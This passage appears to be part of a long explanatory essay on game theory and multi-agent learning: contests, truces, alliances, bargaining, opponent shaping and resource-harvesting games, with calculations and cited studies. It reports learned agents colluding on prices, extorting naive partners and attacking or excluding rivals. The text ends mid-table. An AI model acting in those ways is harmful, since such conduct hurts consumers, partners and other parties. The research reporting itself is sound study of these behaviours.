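One more unit of effort adds VX/(x + X)² to the first term, and the contender stops adding effort when this gain equals 1. If all contenders spend the same amount, X is (n − 1)x, which gives x = V(n − 1)/n². Together they spend (n − 1)/n of the prize, and each expects a profit of V/n². The table gives all amounts as shares of the prize.

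| Contenders | Effort of each | Total effort | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 22% | 67% | 11% |
| 4 | 19% | 75% | 6% |
| 10 | 9% | 90% | 1% |
| 100 | 1% | 99% | 0.01% |

Each contender fights less hard in a larger group, but the group wastes more in total. As in the one-season fishery, a larger resource doesn't reduce the share wasted. If a prize becomes five times as valuable, ten contenders spend five times as much fighting over it and still waste 90 percent of its value.

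The table assumes that everyone values the prize equally. If two contenders value it at 100 and a third at 40, the third stays out. The first two spend 50 in total, so the third's first unit of effort would give it only a 2 percent chance of winning, which is worth 0.8, less than the unit of effort. According to *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026), at least two contenders always stay in, however much their valuations differ. Many more agents can therefore want a resource than fight over it.

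The rules of the fight also affect how much the number of contenders matters. In some contests, the chance of winning depends on effort raised to some power, so a small lead in effort makes winning much more likely. If that power is 2 or more, two contenders already waste effort worth the entire prize, as *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) points out, so adding more cannot increase the waste. When two contenders act in turn and the second sees the first's effort, they behave just as they would if they acted at the same time. With three or more, *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) finds that the first mover has an advantage and that a small number of contenders can waste effort worth almost the entire prize.

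People spend more on fights than equilibrium predicts, especially in larger groups. In *Bounded rationality and group size in Tullock contests*, Lim, Matros and Turocy (2013) had groups of two, four and nine compete for $10 over ten rounds, with new opponents each round. In equilibrium, each person would spend $2.50 in a pair and $0.99 in a group of nine. But average spending per person did not differ significantly between group sizes. Groups of nine spent $29.35 in total on the $10 prize, and each person would have done best to spend nothing, given what the others spent.

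Participants in the larger groups also learned less from experience. When people changed their spending, they moved toward the more profitable choice 65 percent of the time in pairs but only 49 percent of the time in groups of nine, which is no better than chance. Earlier experiments had mostly found lower individual spending in larger groups, but their participants had faced several group sizes, which may have prompted them to consider the number of opponents.

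### When a truce holds

Contenders that meet repeatedly could all stop fighting and share the prize equally. In *Collusion in Large Contests*, Brookins and Jindapon (2024) worked out when such a truce holds, assuming that any breach leads to a permanent contest.

During the truce, each contender gets V/n per round. If nobody else makes any effort, a lone attacker can take the whole prize with a tiny effort, so it gains V − V/n in that round. In every later round it gets V/n² instead of V/n. The gain is exactly n times the loss per round, so the truce holds if all later rounds together have at least n times the weight of the current one. With a discount factor of δ, this means

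δ/(1 − δ) ≥ n, which gives δ ≥ n/(n + 1)

The contenders could also agree on a partial truce, in which each spends half of what it would in the contest. This still wastes half as much as open conflict, but it makes a surprise attack less profitable because the others are already making some effort.

| Contenders | Critical discount factor, full truce | Critical discount factor, half-effort truce |
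|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

These values are only illustrative and assume that everyone notices a breach, that an equally valuable prize returns every round, and that winning once brings no lasting advantage. An attacker that could eliminate its rivals for good would face no later contests, so being patient would not stop it from attacking.

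The full truce also requires the most patience because a lone attacker takes everything. With three contenders, the critical discount factor falls from 0.75 to 0.43 if the two defenders can keep half of the prize.

In *Group Size and Matching Protocol in Contests*, Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam (2021) compared pairs with groups of three over 25 rounds. Some people kept the same opponents throughout, and others got new ones at random each round. The prize was 180 tokens.

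| Group size | Equilibrium spending | Same opponents | New opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45 | 54 | 59 |
| 3 | 40 | 60 | 56 |

Keeping the same opponents reduced spending in pairs but not in groups of three. Participants saw what each opponent had spent, so they could identify an aggressor. Baik and colleagues attribute the difference to retaliation, which in a group of three also hurts a bystander, as it does with tit-for-tat. Even the fixed pairs spent 20 percent more than the equilibrium amount, so they had not reached a truce. The two-player results come from only four sessions.

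Brookins and Jindapon tested whether patience affects spending in groups of four. With a prize of 120 tokens, people spent about 11 tokens less per round when the discount factor was 0.8, the critical value for a full truce, than when it was 0.5. These results are preliminary, come from conference slides, and cover no other group size.

### Two against one

The truce calculation covers only lone attackers, but with three contenders, two can attack together. If A and B can shut C out for good and split the prize, each gets half of it every round instead of a third, so no amount of patience would make them prefer an equal truce. Their alliance isn't secure either, because C can offer B 60 percent to change sides, and A can then offer C half, which is more than the 40 percent C would have kept. However the prize is divided, two of the three can both get more by splitting it between themselves.

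An alliance gains much less if it still has to fight the third contender. The next table shows this for the Tullock contest, assuming A and B split the prize if either wins.

| | A and B, profit of each | C's profit | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone fights alone | 11% | 11% | 67% |
| A and B agree on their efforts | 12.5% | 25% | 50% |
| A and B choose their efforts separately | 11% | 44% | 33% |

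If allies A and B can bind each other to a level of effort, they fight C as a single contender. They gain a little, but C gains more because it now has one opponent instead of two. If A and B can't bind each other, they face a social dilemma within the alliance. Each tries to leave the fighting to the other, and they end up no better off than if they had fought alone.

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues studied this problem with reinforcement learners in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020). They define an alliance dilemma as a social dilemma that two players face when the other players' strategies are fixed. Their definition of a social dilemma is looser than Dawes's and includes the stag hunt. They generated 1,000 random three-player games in which the players divide a fixed total, and 54 percent of the games contained an alliance dilemma.

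In one of these games, Matching, a player whose choice differs from the other two loses, and the other two split the prize. If C always makes the same choice, A and B can both make the opposite choice and get half each. But if only one of them does so, it gets nothing. Unless A and B started with the winning combination, they learned to copy C, and all three got a third. In Odd One Out, a player whose choice differs from the other two takes everything. A and B both learned never to match C, so C won every time.

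Hughes and colleagues also designed a longer game called Gifting. Each of three players starts with five chips and, on each turn, either gives one to another player or throws one away. Whoever has the most chips at the end wins, and players who tie share the prize. Two players who exchange chips can get half the prize each, but each would do better by accepting chips and giving none back.

Hughes and colleagues first used independent learners, which treat the other agents as part of their environment. These learners threw away all their chips and ended in a three-way tie. But when the researchers replaced one learner with a program that copied another's gifts, the learner being copied learned to give. This suggests that the learners could respond to a reliable partner, though they did not become reliable when trained with one another.

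Next, players could propose a contract each turn, naming a partner and an action for each of them. If two players proposed the same contract, both had to carry it out. When only two of the three players could propose contracts, they consistently shared the prize and left the third with nothing. When all three could, they competed to be in the winning pair.

In another version, players could break a contract but paid a fine as large as the whole prize. Early in training, when they acted more or less at random, they would have learned that contracts lead to fines and stopped signing them. To prevent this, Hughes and colleagues made them sign random contracts some of the time. The players first agreed not to give each other chips, and later learned to exchange them.

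These contracts let two players take the third player's share. They did not increase the total payoff, because the prize was fixed. By contrast, the contracts that Tewolde and colleagues gave their language models could benefit everyone, because cooperation increased the total payoff in those games.

All of these games had three players, so they do not show what learners would do in larger groups. Hughes and colleagues note that the number of possible alliances grows exponentially with the number of agents. If an alliance is any group of at least two agents that leaves somebody out, three agents can form 3 alliances, ten can form 1,012, and twenty can form more than a million.

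### The three-way duel

A third contender can also make strength a disadvantage. In *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*, Amengual and Toral analyse a duel among three players who hit their targets 100, 80 and 50 percent of the time. Chance decides who shoots next, and the last survivor wins. If everyone picked targets at random, the best shot would win 43 percent of the time and the worst shot 22 percent.

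Each of the three players does best by shooting at its stronger opponent, so the two weaker players aim at the best shot, which dies first 57 percent of the time. Nobody aims at the worst shot until only two players remain. The worst shot wins 36 percent of the time, the middle player 35 percent, and the best shot only 29 percent.

If three players shoot in a fixed order, starting with the weakest, the weakest may do best by missing on purpose. The other two then shoot at each other, and the weakest gets the next shot at the survivor. *On the Nash Equilibria of a Simple Discounted Duel* (2023) cites the computer scientist Donald Knuth's explanation that a player who passes gives an opponent no reason to shoot back.

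Amengual and Toral simulated duels among three or more players in which everyone shoots at the strongest opponent and accuracies are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. With three players, those who never missed still won most often. With four, those who hit about 45 percent of the time did best, and the most successful accuracy moved toward zero as the number of players increased to 50.

This advantage of the weak depends on what happens to the losers. In another version, a player who is hit joins the shooter's side instead of leaving the game. With the original three accuracies, the strongest side wins 39 percent of the time and the weakest only 23 percent. This version may better describe agents that take over their defeated rivals' resources. The simulations also leave out alliances.

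A third player can prevent a fight. Between two perfect shots, whoever fires first wins, but if three take turns, a player who shoots one opponent is then shot by the other. *Quantum two and three person duels* describes this as a paradox in which none of the three wants to fire. This restraint ends as soon as one player drops out, but unlike a truce, it does not depend on punishment in later rounds of a repeated game.

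An outsider with no claim to the prize can also mediate between two rivals. It could hold the prize and give each rival an equal share, or it could choose the rivals' moves for them, as the mediators did in experiments by Tewolde and colleagues.

### Bargaining over shares

Agents can avoid a fight by agreeing on how to divide the resource. In the standard model for two, they take turns proposing a division until one of them accepts, and each round of delay reduces the value of the prize by the discount factor. If a proposer can expect a share s, a responder that refuses will get s in the next round, which is worth δs now. The proposer therefore offers δs and keeps the rest, so

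s = 1 − δs, which gives s = 1/(1 + δ)

With a discount factor of 0.9, the first proposer gets 53 percent. Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1982 that no other division is an equilibrium if players carry out a threat only when it is in their interest at that point. *Binding Agreements I* (Ray, 2006) gives a short proof.

Avner Shaked and María Herrero found that this result fails when three or more players must all agree. If the players are patient enough, almost any division can be an equilibrium, even one that gives everything to a single player.

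In Ray's explanation, everyone expects A to take the whole prize, and the others accept this because a player that refuses will get nothing later either. If A offers a different division, a responder with a small share can refuse it, and everyone then expects that responder to take the whole prize in the next round. At least one of the n − 1 responders gets no more than 1/(n − 1) of the prize, and prefers to refuse if δ is greater than that. The same threat can support other divisions, because any proposer that departs from the expected one ends up with nothing.

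*Multiplayer Bargaining with Delayed Agreement* (Carvalho, 2015) describes equilibria in which three or more players agree late or keep making proposals for ever. These equilibria require a discount factor above 0.5 with three players, but only above 0.11 with ten. They don't exist with two players, because a proposer could offer its only opponent the whole prize now, which is better than the whole prize later.

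Some restrictions make the outcome predictable again. Ray shows that players divide the prize almost equally if they ignore earlier offers and refusals. With three players, a discount factor of 0.9 and a rule that whoever refuses makes the next proposal, the first proposer gets 36 percent and the others get 32 percent each. Chae and Kim (2019) describe earlier models in which a proposer makes an offer to one player at a time, which also leads to a single equilibrium. Groups of three or more agents may therefore need a shared procedure or convention that two agents would not need.

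Majority rule lets players leave someone out of a deal. Herings, Meshalkin and Predtetchinski (2018) describe a well-known three-player equilibrium in which the proposer offers one other player a third of the prize multiplied by the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.9, the proposer keeps 70 percent, its partner gets 30 percent, and the third player gets nothing.

As in the three-way duel, strength can be a disadvantage in bargaining. Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2017) studied players who receive different amounts if negotiations break down. A player with a better fallback gets more when everyone must agree, but can get less under majority rule, because proposers have reason to choose a partner who will accept a smaller share. The paper's three-person experiments supported several of the model's predictions, but not all.

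Requiring everyone's consent protects each player from exclusion but makes it easier to block a deal. Miettinen and Vanberg (2023) analysed bargaining in which players can commit in advance to rejecting anything below a certain share, though the commitment may not bind. If everyone must agree, an inefficient equilibrium always exists, and efficient ones exist only if the group is small enough and commitments are likely enough to bind. Under majority rule, every equilibrium is efficient.

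### Private information

Agreement is harder still when each agent alone knows how much it would lose from a deal. Suppose a provider offers 8 units per assistant if all the assistants accept a cap on their requests. Each assistant would lose either 2 or 10 units under the cap, with equal probability, and only that assistant knows which. They can divide the provider's payment as they like, but any of them can veto the deal.

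Two assistants can solve this problem. If both report a cost of 2, each receives a payment of 8. If one reports 10, it receives 10 and the other receives 6. If both report 10, they turn down the offer, because the cap would cost them 20 units and bring in only 16. An assistant with a cost of 2 could claim 10 to get a larger payment, but half the time the other would also report 10 and they would turn down the offer. On average it gains 5 units by being honest and 4 by lying.

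With three assistants, the lie ruins the deal only if both of the others report 10, which happens a quarter of the time. No division of the payment can then keep everyone honest and willing to take part while ensuring that every worthwhile deal goes through. With twenty assistants, a single lie ruins the deal less than 1 percent of the time. Low-cost assistants will therefore claim a cost of 10 unless they get nearly that much for telling the truth, but the provider pays only 8 per assistant. Because the average cost is 6, the cap is nearly always worthwhile for a large group, but the group will rarely accept it.

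Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, proved that if everyone must agree and each agent's private valuation is independent of the others', the probability that the group accepts a worthwhile proposal goes to zero as the group grows. They give an example in which this happens even though everyone knows that accepting would be efficient. The result depends on each agent's right to refuse, so a provider that can impose the cap does not face this problem.

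## How learning algorithms fare with more than two learners

Reinforcement learners may never find a cooperative equilibrium, because each learns by trial and error while the agents around it do the same.

### Why independent learners drift to defection

After each batch of rounds, an independent learner changes its behaviour in whatever direction would have raised its payoff if the others had acted the same way. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) call such an agent a naive learner in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*.

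Suppose two such learners control the assistants in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each begins by restraining its rate half the time at random. If the other restrains with probability p, restraint earns 3p on average and flooding earns 1 + 4p. Flooding therefore earns 1 + p more, which is 1.5 points at the start, so both learners flood more often. This lowers p, but flooding still earns at least 1 point more, so they continue until both always flood. Their average payoff falls from 2.25 to 1.

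In a repeated game, a player could benefit from restraint if the other player responds to it. Suppose Column is more likely to restrain after Row has restrained, by a margin q. At the start, Row loses 1.5 points by restraining and gains 3.5q on average in the next round. With a discount factor of 0.9, Row comes out ahead only if q is above 0.48. But an untrained partner acts roughly at random, so q is close to zero, and Row learns to flood before its partner has learned to respond. Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, describe the usual result as unconditional mutual defection, even though the game has better equilibria.

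Language models don't start with random behavior, and many cooperate at first, but reinforcement learning can make them greedy. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues trained several open models with ordinary reinforcement learning in three two-player games. The models' payoffs fell to the level of greedy play in all three.

### What additional learners change

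With more agents, each learner's own act may matter less to it. Suppose that agents play the public goods game repeatedly, and that each of the others contributes q more units whenever its partners' average contribution in the previous round was one unit higher. If a learner contributes one extra unit, that average rises by 1/(n − 1) for each of the others, and together they give q more in the next round. In groups of three or more, they then respond to one another's increases too. For the extra unit to pay off, q must be at least

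(1 − m) / (δ × (m + (1 − m)(n − 2)/(n − 1)))

The table gives this value for a discount factor of 0.9.

| n | q needed if r = 1.6 | q needed if m = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 | no dilemma |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 7 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 10 | more than 1 | 0.71 |

If the multiplier is fixed, weak reciprocity is enough to make contributing worthwhile in a pair, but in a group of ten it would not be worthwhile even if partners matched the average exactly. If m is fixed instead, larger groups need less reciprocity. Even then, learners that start with q near zero are far below 0.71.

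A second difficulty is that all the agents change while they learn. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, note that standard learning algorithms assume a stable environment and often fail without one. If each partner has an independent 10 percent chance of changing its behaviour noticeably between two updates, a learner in a pair faces the same behaviour as before 90 percent of the time. In a group of ten, where the learner has nine partners, this falls to 39 percent, so what it has just learned is more often out of date.

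In threshold games, cooperation succeeds only if enough agents try it in the same round. Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023) used such a game in *Leading the Pack*, requiring three cooperators in groups of both four and five. If everyone chooses at random, a group of five has at least three cooperators in 16 of the 32 possible combinations of choices, or 50 percent. A group of four has at least three in 5 of 16, or 31 percent. The fifth player makes success more likely because the required number of cooperators stays the same.

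If a majority is always required, random play succeeds half the time in any group with an odd number of players. But a small drift toward defection reduces the chance of success far more in a large group than in a small one. If each agent cooperates 40 percent of the time instead of 50, the chance of a majority falls to 32 percent in a group of five and to about 2 percent in a group of 101.

These odds measure how often a group will succeed by chance, not whether an agent gains by contributing. In Souly and colleagues' game, success gave everyone 5 points and each contributor gave up 3. Contributing was therefore worthwhile only if it had at least a 60 percent chance of making the difference, which happens when exactly two others contribute. Under random play that chance is 37.5 percent in both groups, and it never reaches 45 percent at any rate of cooperation the agents might share. Learners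 that start out alike and don't yet react to one another will therefore drift away from contributing in either group. To avoid this, they would have to take on different roles, with some contributing and others not.

### Pricing algorithms that learned to collude

Independent learners do not always end up defecting. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated firms that set prices by Q-learning. A Q-learner keeps a table estimating the long-run payoff of each action in each situation, and updates that estimate each time it tries the action there. The actions were 15 possible prices, and the situation was the prices all the firms charged in the previous round. In the next table, a profit gain of 0 percent means the profit from ordinary competition, and 100 percent means the profit the firms would make by pricing as a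 monopoly.

| Firms | Entries in each firm's table | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,375 | 85% |
| 3 | 50,625 | 64% |
| 4 | 759,375 | 56% |

When the researchers forced one firm to cut its price, the other cut its own for a few rounds, and then both returned to high prices. Unlike the assistants in the example above, these learners could base their prices on past ones, and they typically had hundreds of thousands of rounds to explore. Learners with that much practice can discover that a price cut sets off a response.

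Collusion weakened with each added firm but persisted with four, whereas in Huck, Normann and Oechssler's experiment with people, groups of four or five sellers never showed restraint. The figures don't show why the algorithms' collusion weakened, because a third firm makes undercutting more tempting but also makes each firm's table 15 times as large, so the firm tries each entry less often.

Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, tested whether such learners would still collude outside the market in which they had trained. Collusion consistently broke down and prices returned to the competitive equilibrium, because the agents had adapted too closely to the strategies of the rivals they trained with. Collusion became more robust when the researchers limited the strategies that the agents could learn. The profit gains in the table come from algorithms that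 learned together for a long time, so they may overstate what independently trained algorithms would achieve when they first compete.

### When even finding an equilibrium is hard

A cleverer algorithm might calculate a cooperative equilibrium instead of searching for one by trial and error. This is practical for two players because a computer can quickly find the kind of plan and threat that the folk theorem describes.

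Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2007), in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem*, proved that this ease does not extend to three players. Finding any equilibrium of a repeated game with three or more players, even an approximate one, is in general as hard as finding an equilibrium of a one-shot game with one player fewer. For a one-shot game with two players, that problem is among the hardest in a class called PPAD. A solution always exists, but nobody knows an algorithm that finds one in a reasonable time when the game has many actions, and most computer scientists doubt that such an algorithm exists.

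The proof takes any one-shot game for two players and adds a third, the kibitzer, who suggests a different action for one of them. If the suggestion would have earned that player more, the player pays the kibitzer the difference, and if it would have earned less, the kibitzer pays the player. Each of the three can avoid losing money on average by responding well to the others, and the payments cancel out, so in equilibrium all three earn zero. That is possible only if neither of the original players could have gained by switching actions. Anyone who finds an equilibrium of the repeated three-player game has therefore also found one for the original game.

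Punishments can be hard to calculate too. In a pair, the punisher can easily calculate which move hurts the other most. With three players, the two punishers must also match their random moves to each other. Borgs and colleagues describe a game in which two players each pick a point in a network and one of three colours for it. The third player wins by guessing one of their points, or if their colours are inconsistent. The two can hold the third to the lowest possible payoff only if they have found a way to colour the whole network so that no two linked points match, which is a famously difficult problem.

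Some learning algorithms guarantee that, in the long run, an agent does nearly as well as if it had always taken the single action that was best in hindsight. Borgs and colleagues conclude that with three or more players, no efficient general-purpose algorithm is always an agent's best choice when the others use it too, so an agent may gain by using a different one.

All of this holds for games in general, but many simple games are exceptions. In a public goods game, everyone can see that universal defection is an equilibrium and that withholding contributions is the worst available punishment. Borgs and colleagues also note that equilibria are easy to approximate when players have only a few actions and payoffs depend only on how many players choose each. The difficulty is more likely to matter when agents have many actions. For example, calculating the worst punishment is hard even in games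 where agents choose routes through a network that slows down as more agents use it.

Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2019), in *The truth behind the myth of the Folk theorem*, showed that an approximate equilibrium can be found efficiently under slightly different assumptions. The players are programs that have limited computing time and can remember their earlier calculations, and public-key cryptography is secure. The punishers use encryption to agree on coordinated random moves that the defector cannot predict, which once again makes the punishment easy to calculate. Real AI agents also have limited computing time, so this model may fit them better. But even if an equilibrium can be constructed efficiently, agents trained separately by other methods may not reach one.

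### Learners that anticipate other learners

Opponent shaping takes into account that the other agents are also learning. Foerster and colleagues introduced the first well-known method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), in 2018. A naive learner estimates how a change in its behaviour would affect its payoff against the others' current behaviour, whereas a LOLA learner predicts the others' next learning step and estimates the effect after that step. If Row restrains only when Column has restrained, Column's next update will make it restrain more often, and LOLA includes the resulting benefit in Row's estimated payoff. Two LOLA learners can discover tit-for-tat this way.

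LOLA needs the other learner's internal parameters and learning rule to make this prediction. The prediction extends only a step or so ahead and assumes that the other is a naive learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. In a group of n, LOLA would need predictions for n − 1 learners, each reacting to all the rest.

Lu and colleagues designed Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS) to avoid these problems. M-FOS needs no model of the other agent's learning rule. It treats each whole episode of the game as a single move in a larger game. After every episode, the other agent updates its behaviour and M-FOS chooses its own behaviour for the next one. M-FOS is trained on its total reward over many episodes, so it can learn to accept an early loss if this steers the other agent towards behaviour that gives M-FOS more reward later.

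Khan and colleagues developed SHAPER, which simplifies M-FOS to a single network. The network's memory stores what happened within an episode, which allows it to reciprocate, and carries over between episodes, which reveals how the other agent is learning. In a grid version of the prisoner's dilemma, SHAPER earned 22.4 points per episode and its naive partner earned 21.5. When an ordinary learner took SHAPER's place, each player earned less than 7 points.

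But shaping does not have to benefit the other side. M-FOS learned extortion against naive learners in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. It cooperated just enough to keep cooperation worthwhile for its partner and took most of the gains itself.

### Shaping three to five players

Souly and colleagues were the first to extend these methods beyond two players. They compared SHAPER, LOLA and naive learners in groups of three, four and five. Besides the threshold game, they used a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt that required a majority to cooperate, and the snowdrift game, in which one player can clear a road for everyone and those who shovel share the work.

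With one shaper among naive learners, SHAPER usually produced a higher total payoff than LOLA, and both often did better than a group of only naive learners. The advantage shrank as players were added. SHAPER exploited its partners in every three-player game but had mixed success in larger groups, and it did worst in the threshold game and the stag hunt.

The effect of n on payoffs varied by game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator always gave up 1 point and gave each of the others 2, so cooperating gave the others a total of 4 points in a group of three and 8 in a group of five. Shaping did worse there as n grew, even though cooperation had become more valuable. In the stag hunt, each hunter who joined a successful hunt added a fixed 6 points that the whole group shared, so a hunter's own return fell from 2 points in a group of three to 1.2 in a group of five, while each hunter still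 gave up 3 points. Either weaker shaping or the weaker incentive could explain poor results in that game.

Adding more shapers helped only in some games. In snowdrift, it raised the total payoff because the shapers could coordinate on which naive learner would do the shovelling. In the prisoner's dilemma, the total payoff was highest when about a third of the players were shapers. When most players were shapers, the shapers exploited the remaining naive learners too heavily. In the threshold game and the stag hunt, two shapers in a group of three split the roles, one cooperating and the other defecting, but shapers failed to coordinate in larger groups.

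The experiments used small networks in simple games, with five training runs per condition, and newer methods have since replaced both LOLA and SHAPER. The experiments also tested groups of only up to five learners, so they can't show where the decline would end.

### Newer methods, mostly for two players

Research in 2025 and 2026 has made shaping require less computation and less inside information. Meulemans and colleagues' learning-aware policy gradients (2025) train an agent over a period long enough to include many of its partner's updates. Weis and colleagues summarise the Meulemans team's explanation of how this leads to cooperation: an agent that can influence naive learners first learns to extort them, but when two such agents meet, each pushes the other toward cooperation until both cooperate.

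Weis and colleagues found that learning agents can come to cooperate with one another without special mechanisms. They trained agents to adapt to a partner within a single game of 100 rounds. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against randomly generated fixed strategies. Agents that trained only with other learners, or were told whom they were facing, ended in mutual defection. Being able to work out a stranger's strategy made the agents open to influence, which made cooperation possible. All the games had two players. In a larger group, an agent would have to work out several strategies from the same history.

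Language models can shape each other too. In Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi's *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), two copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, learned mutual defection when trained as naive learners and earned 1 point each per round. When one copy became a shaper, it earned 3.96 points and its partner 0.10. Shaping helped both players in a stag hunt, where naive learners settled on the hare in 90 percent of runs but a shaper led both players to the stag every time. These games also had only two players, as did those in Lee, Wang and colleagues' *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026). Their method trains a learning rule that, once in use, needs only the agent's own experience, and it ranked first in a tournament against earlier shapers.

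Advantage Alignment has gone further beyond two players. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues introduced it in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024), where they also applied it to a harvesting game with several agents. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out for an agent than the agent's average prospects. An ordinary learner reinforces actions in proportion to its own advantage, A_i. Advantage Alignment uses

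A_i + βγ × (discounted sum of i's past advantages) × (sum of the others' current advantages)

where γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the effect. When an agent has been doing well, it reinforces actions that help the others, and when it has been doing badly, it reinforces actions that hurt them. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the result resembles tit-for-tat. Piche and colleagues used the method to train language models that cooperated in their two-player games and resisted exploitation by greedy agents.

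With more than two agents, the formula has the same weakness as tit-for-tat. The sum of past advantages measures how well an agent has done but doesn't identify who was responsible, so if one other agent behaves badly, the agent turns against all of them.

Even so, Advantage Alignment worked in a test that varied the number of agents. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated economy in which companies can spend money to reduce climate risk for everyone, and investors choose which companies to fund. The researchers increased the number of companies and investors together, up to ten agents, while keeping the initial capital the same. Advantage Alignment reached about the same total wealth at every size except the smallest.

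Learners rewarded for the whole group's payoff did worse. They failed to find the best policies once there were more than two companies and two investors, even though they had no selfish incentive. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues suspect that each agent had trouble telling its own effect on the total from everyone else's. The public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6 shows how this could happen. Each unit an agent contributes raises the group's total by 0.6. If the others contribute at random, their choices typically move the total up or down by 0.3 in a pair, 0.9 in a group of ten and 3 in a group of 100.

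Advantage Alignment succeeded under helpful training conditions. All the companies shared one set of parameters, as did all the investors, and each agent's updates used information about the others' payoffs. The comparison learners did not share parameters in the main experiment, because sharing made them perform worse. The simulation also became a social dilemma only after the researchers made spending on climate protection 70 times as effective as in the original version. Companies with separate owners would probably not train copies of one program together or reveal their payoffs to rivals, so the fact that ten learners can find cooperation under joint training does not show that ten independently trained rivals would.

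## Reinforcement learners competing for limited resources

An agent in a prisoner's dilemma cooperates or defects with a single move, but an agent that harvests a resource such as fruit over hundreds of steps has to learn how to do either. It must learn which fruit to leave and when to come back if it is to show restraint, and how to chase and take aim if it is to shut out a rival. One of these skills may be much harder to learn than the other.

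### Cooperation as a course of behaviour

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) defined the sequential social dilemma, a game that lasts many steps and in which "cooperate" and "defect" stand for whole policies. A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick its next action from what it observes.

To test whether a two-player game is a social dilemma, the researchers let cooperative and defecting policies play each other and enter the average payoffs in a table like the one for the prisoner's dilemma. R must be greater than P, S and the average of T and S. Defecting must also give a higher payoff than cooperating, either against a cooperator (T > R), which they call greed, or against a defector (P > S), which they call fear. The stag hunt qualifies through fear alone. Because cooperation in these games is a matter of degree,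 researchers have to choose a measure, such as how often an agent attacks, and decide how much of it counts as defecting.

A Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, shows the payoffs in larger groups. It has one curve for a cooperator's payoff and one for a defector's, both plotted against the number of other agents that cooperate. In a five-player public goods game with m at 0.4, for example, a contributor's payoff rises from 0.4 when nobody else contributes to 2 when all four others do, while a defector's rises from 1 to 2.6. The defector's curve is 0.6 higher everywhere, yet everyone gets 2 if all cooperate and only 1 if all defect.

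*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses these curves to define the dilemma for any number of players. Full cooperation must give a higher reward than full defection and than being exploited by defectors. The defector's curve must also be higher than the cooperator's when few others cooperate, when many do, or both.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

In Gathering, Leibo and colleagues' first game, two agents collect apples on a grid for 1 point each. They can also fire a beam, which earns no points but removes an agent from the game for a set time after two hits. Each apple grows back after a fixed delay, so the agents can compete for apples but cannot exhaust the supply. An agent cooperates by not firing at the other.

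The researchers varied how long apples took to grow back, which determines how scarce they are, and how long an agent stayed out of play after being hit. They trained two independent learners in each setting and counted how often the learners fired while both were in play. The learners fired more when apples were scarcer and when a hit removed an agent for longer.

Whether an agent gains by firing at its rival should depend on how scarce the apples are and how long the rival is removed. Suppose an agent can pick at most 50 apples in 100 steps. If 100 apples grow in that time, both agents can pick 50, and neither gains by removing the other. If only 20 grow, they get 10 each, but an agent whose rival is away the whole time gets all 20. Aiming takes time away from picking, so firing helps only if the rival then stays away long enough to make up for it.

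Most settings that met the definition of a dilemma had the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Two aggressive agents took turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never did.

Patience supports cooperation in repeated games, but in Gathering, more patient agents, those with a higher discount factor, attacked more, because an attack takes time now and brings extra apples later. An apple 50 steps away is worth 61 percent of an apple now at a discount factor of 0.99 per step, but only half a percent at 0.9. When apples were very plentiful, even patient agents did not learn to attack.

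In the second game, Wolfpack, two agents play wolves hunting a prey animal. When one catches it, each wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, and the reward is larger if both are close enough. The wolves hunted together more often when this bonus or the distance was larger. Some pairs met first and then chased the prey, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner. Leibo and colleagues varied the benefit of cooperation in this game but not the supply of prey, so the results don't show how scarcity affects cooperation.

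Both games can produce the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, but larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain that larger networks helped agents learn the harder behaviour in each game. In Gathering, hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and in Wolfpack, hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. By default, these networks had only two hidden layers of 32 units, so the comparison is weak evidence about today's far larger systems.

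Gathering always had two learners, so its results show the effect of scarcity but not of the number of agents. With two agents, a successful attacker's share of scarce apples rises from half to all of them. With three, it rises only from a third to a half, and the remaining rival gains as much without attacking. With twelve, it rises from 8.3 to 9.1 percent. On this reasoning, large groups should fight less, unless agents compete mainly with the few rivals near them.

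### Harvest and learned exclusion

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) found in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* that learners in a group of twelve fought each other. Their game, later known as Harvest, also lets agents destroy the resource, because the chance that an apple grows back depends on how many other apples remain within two squares of it.

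| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
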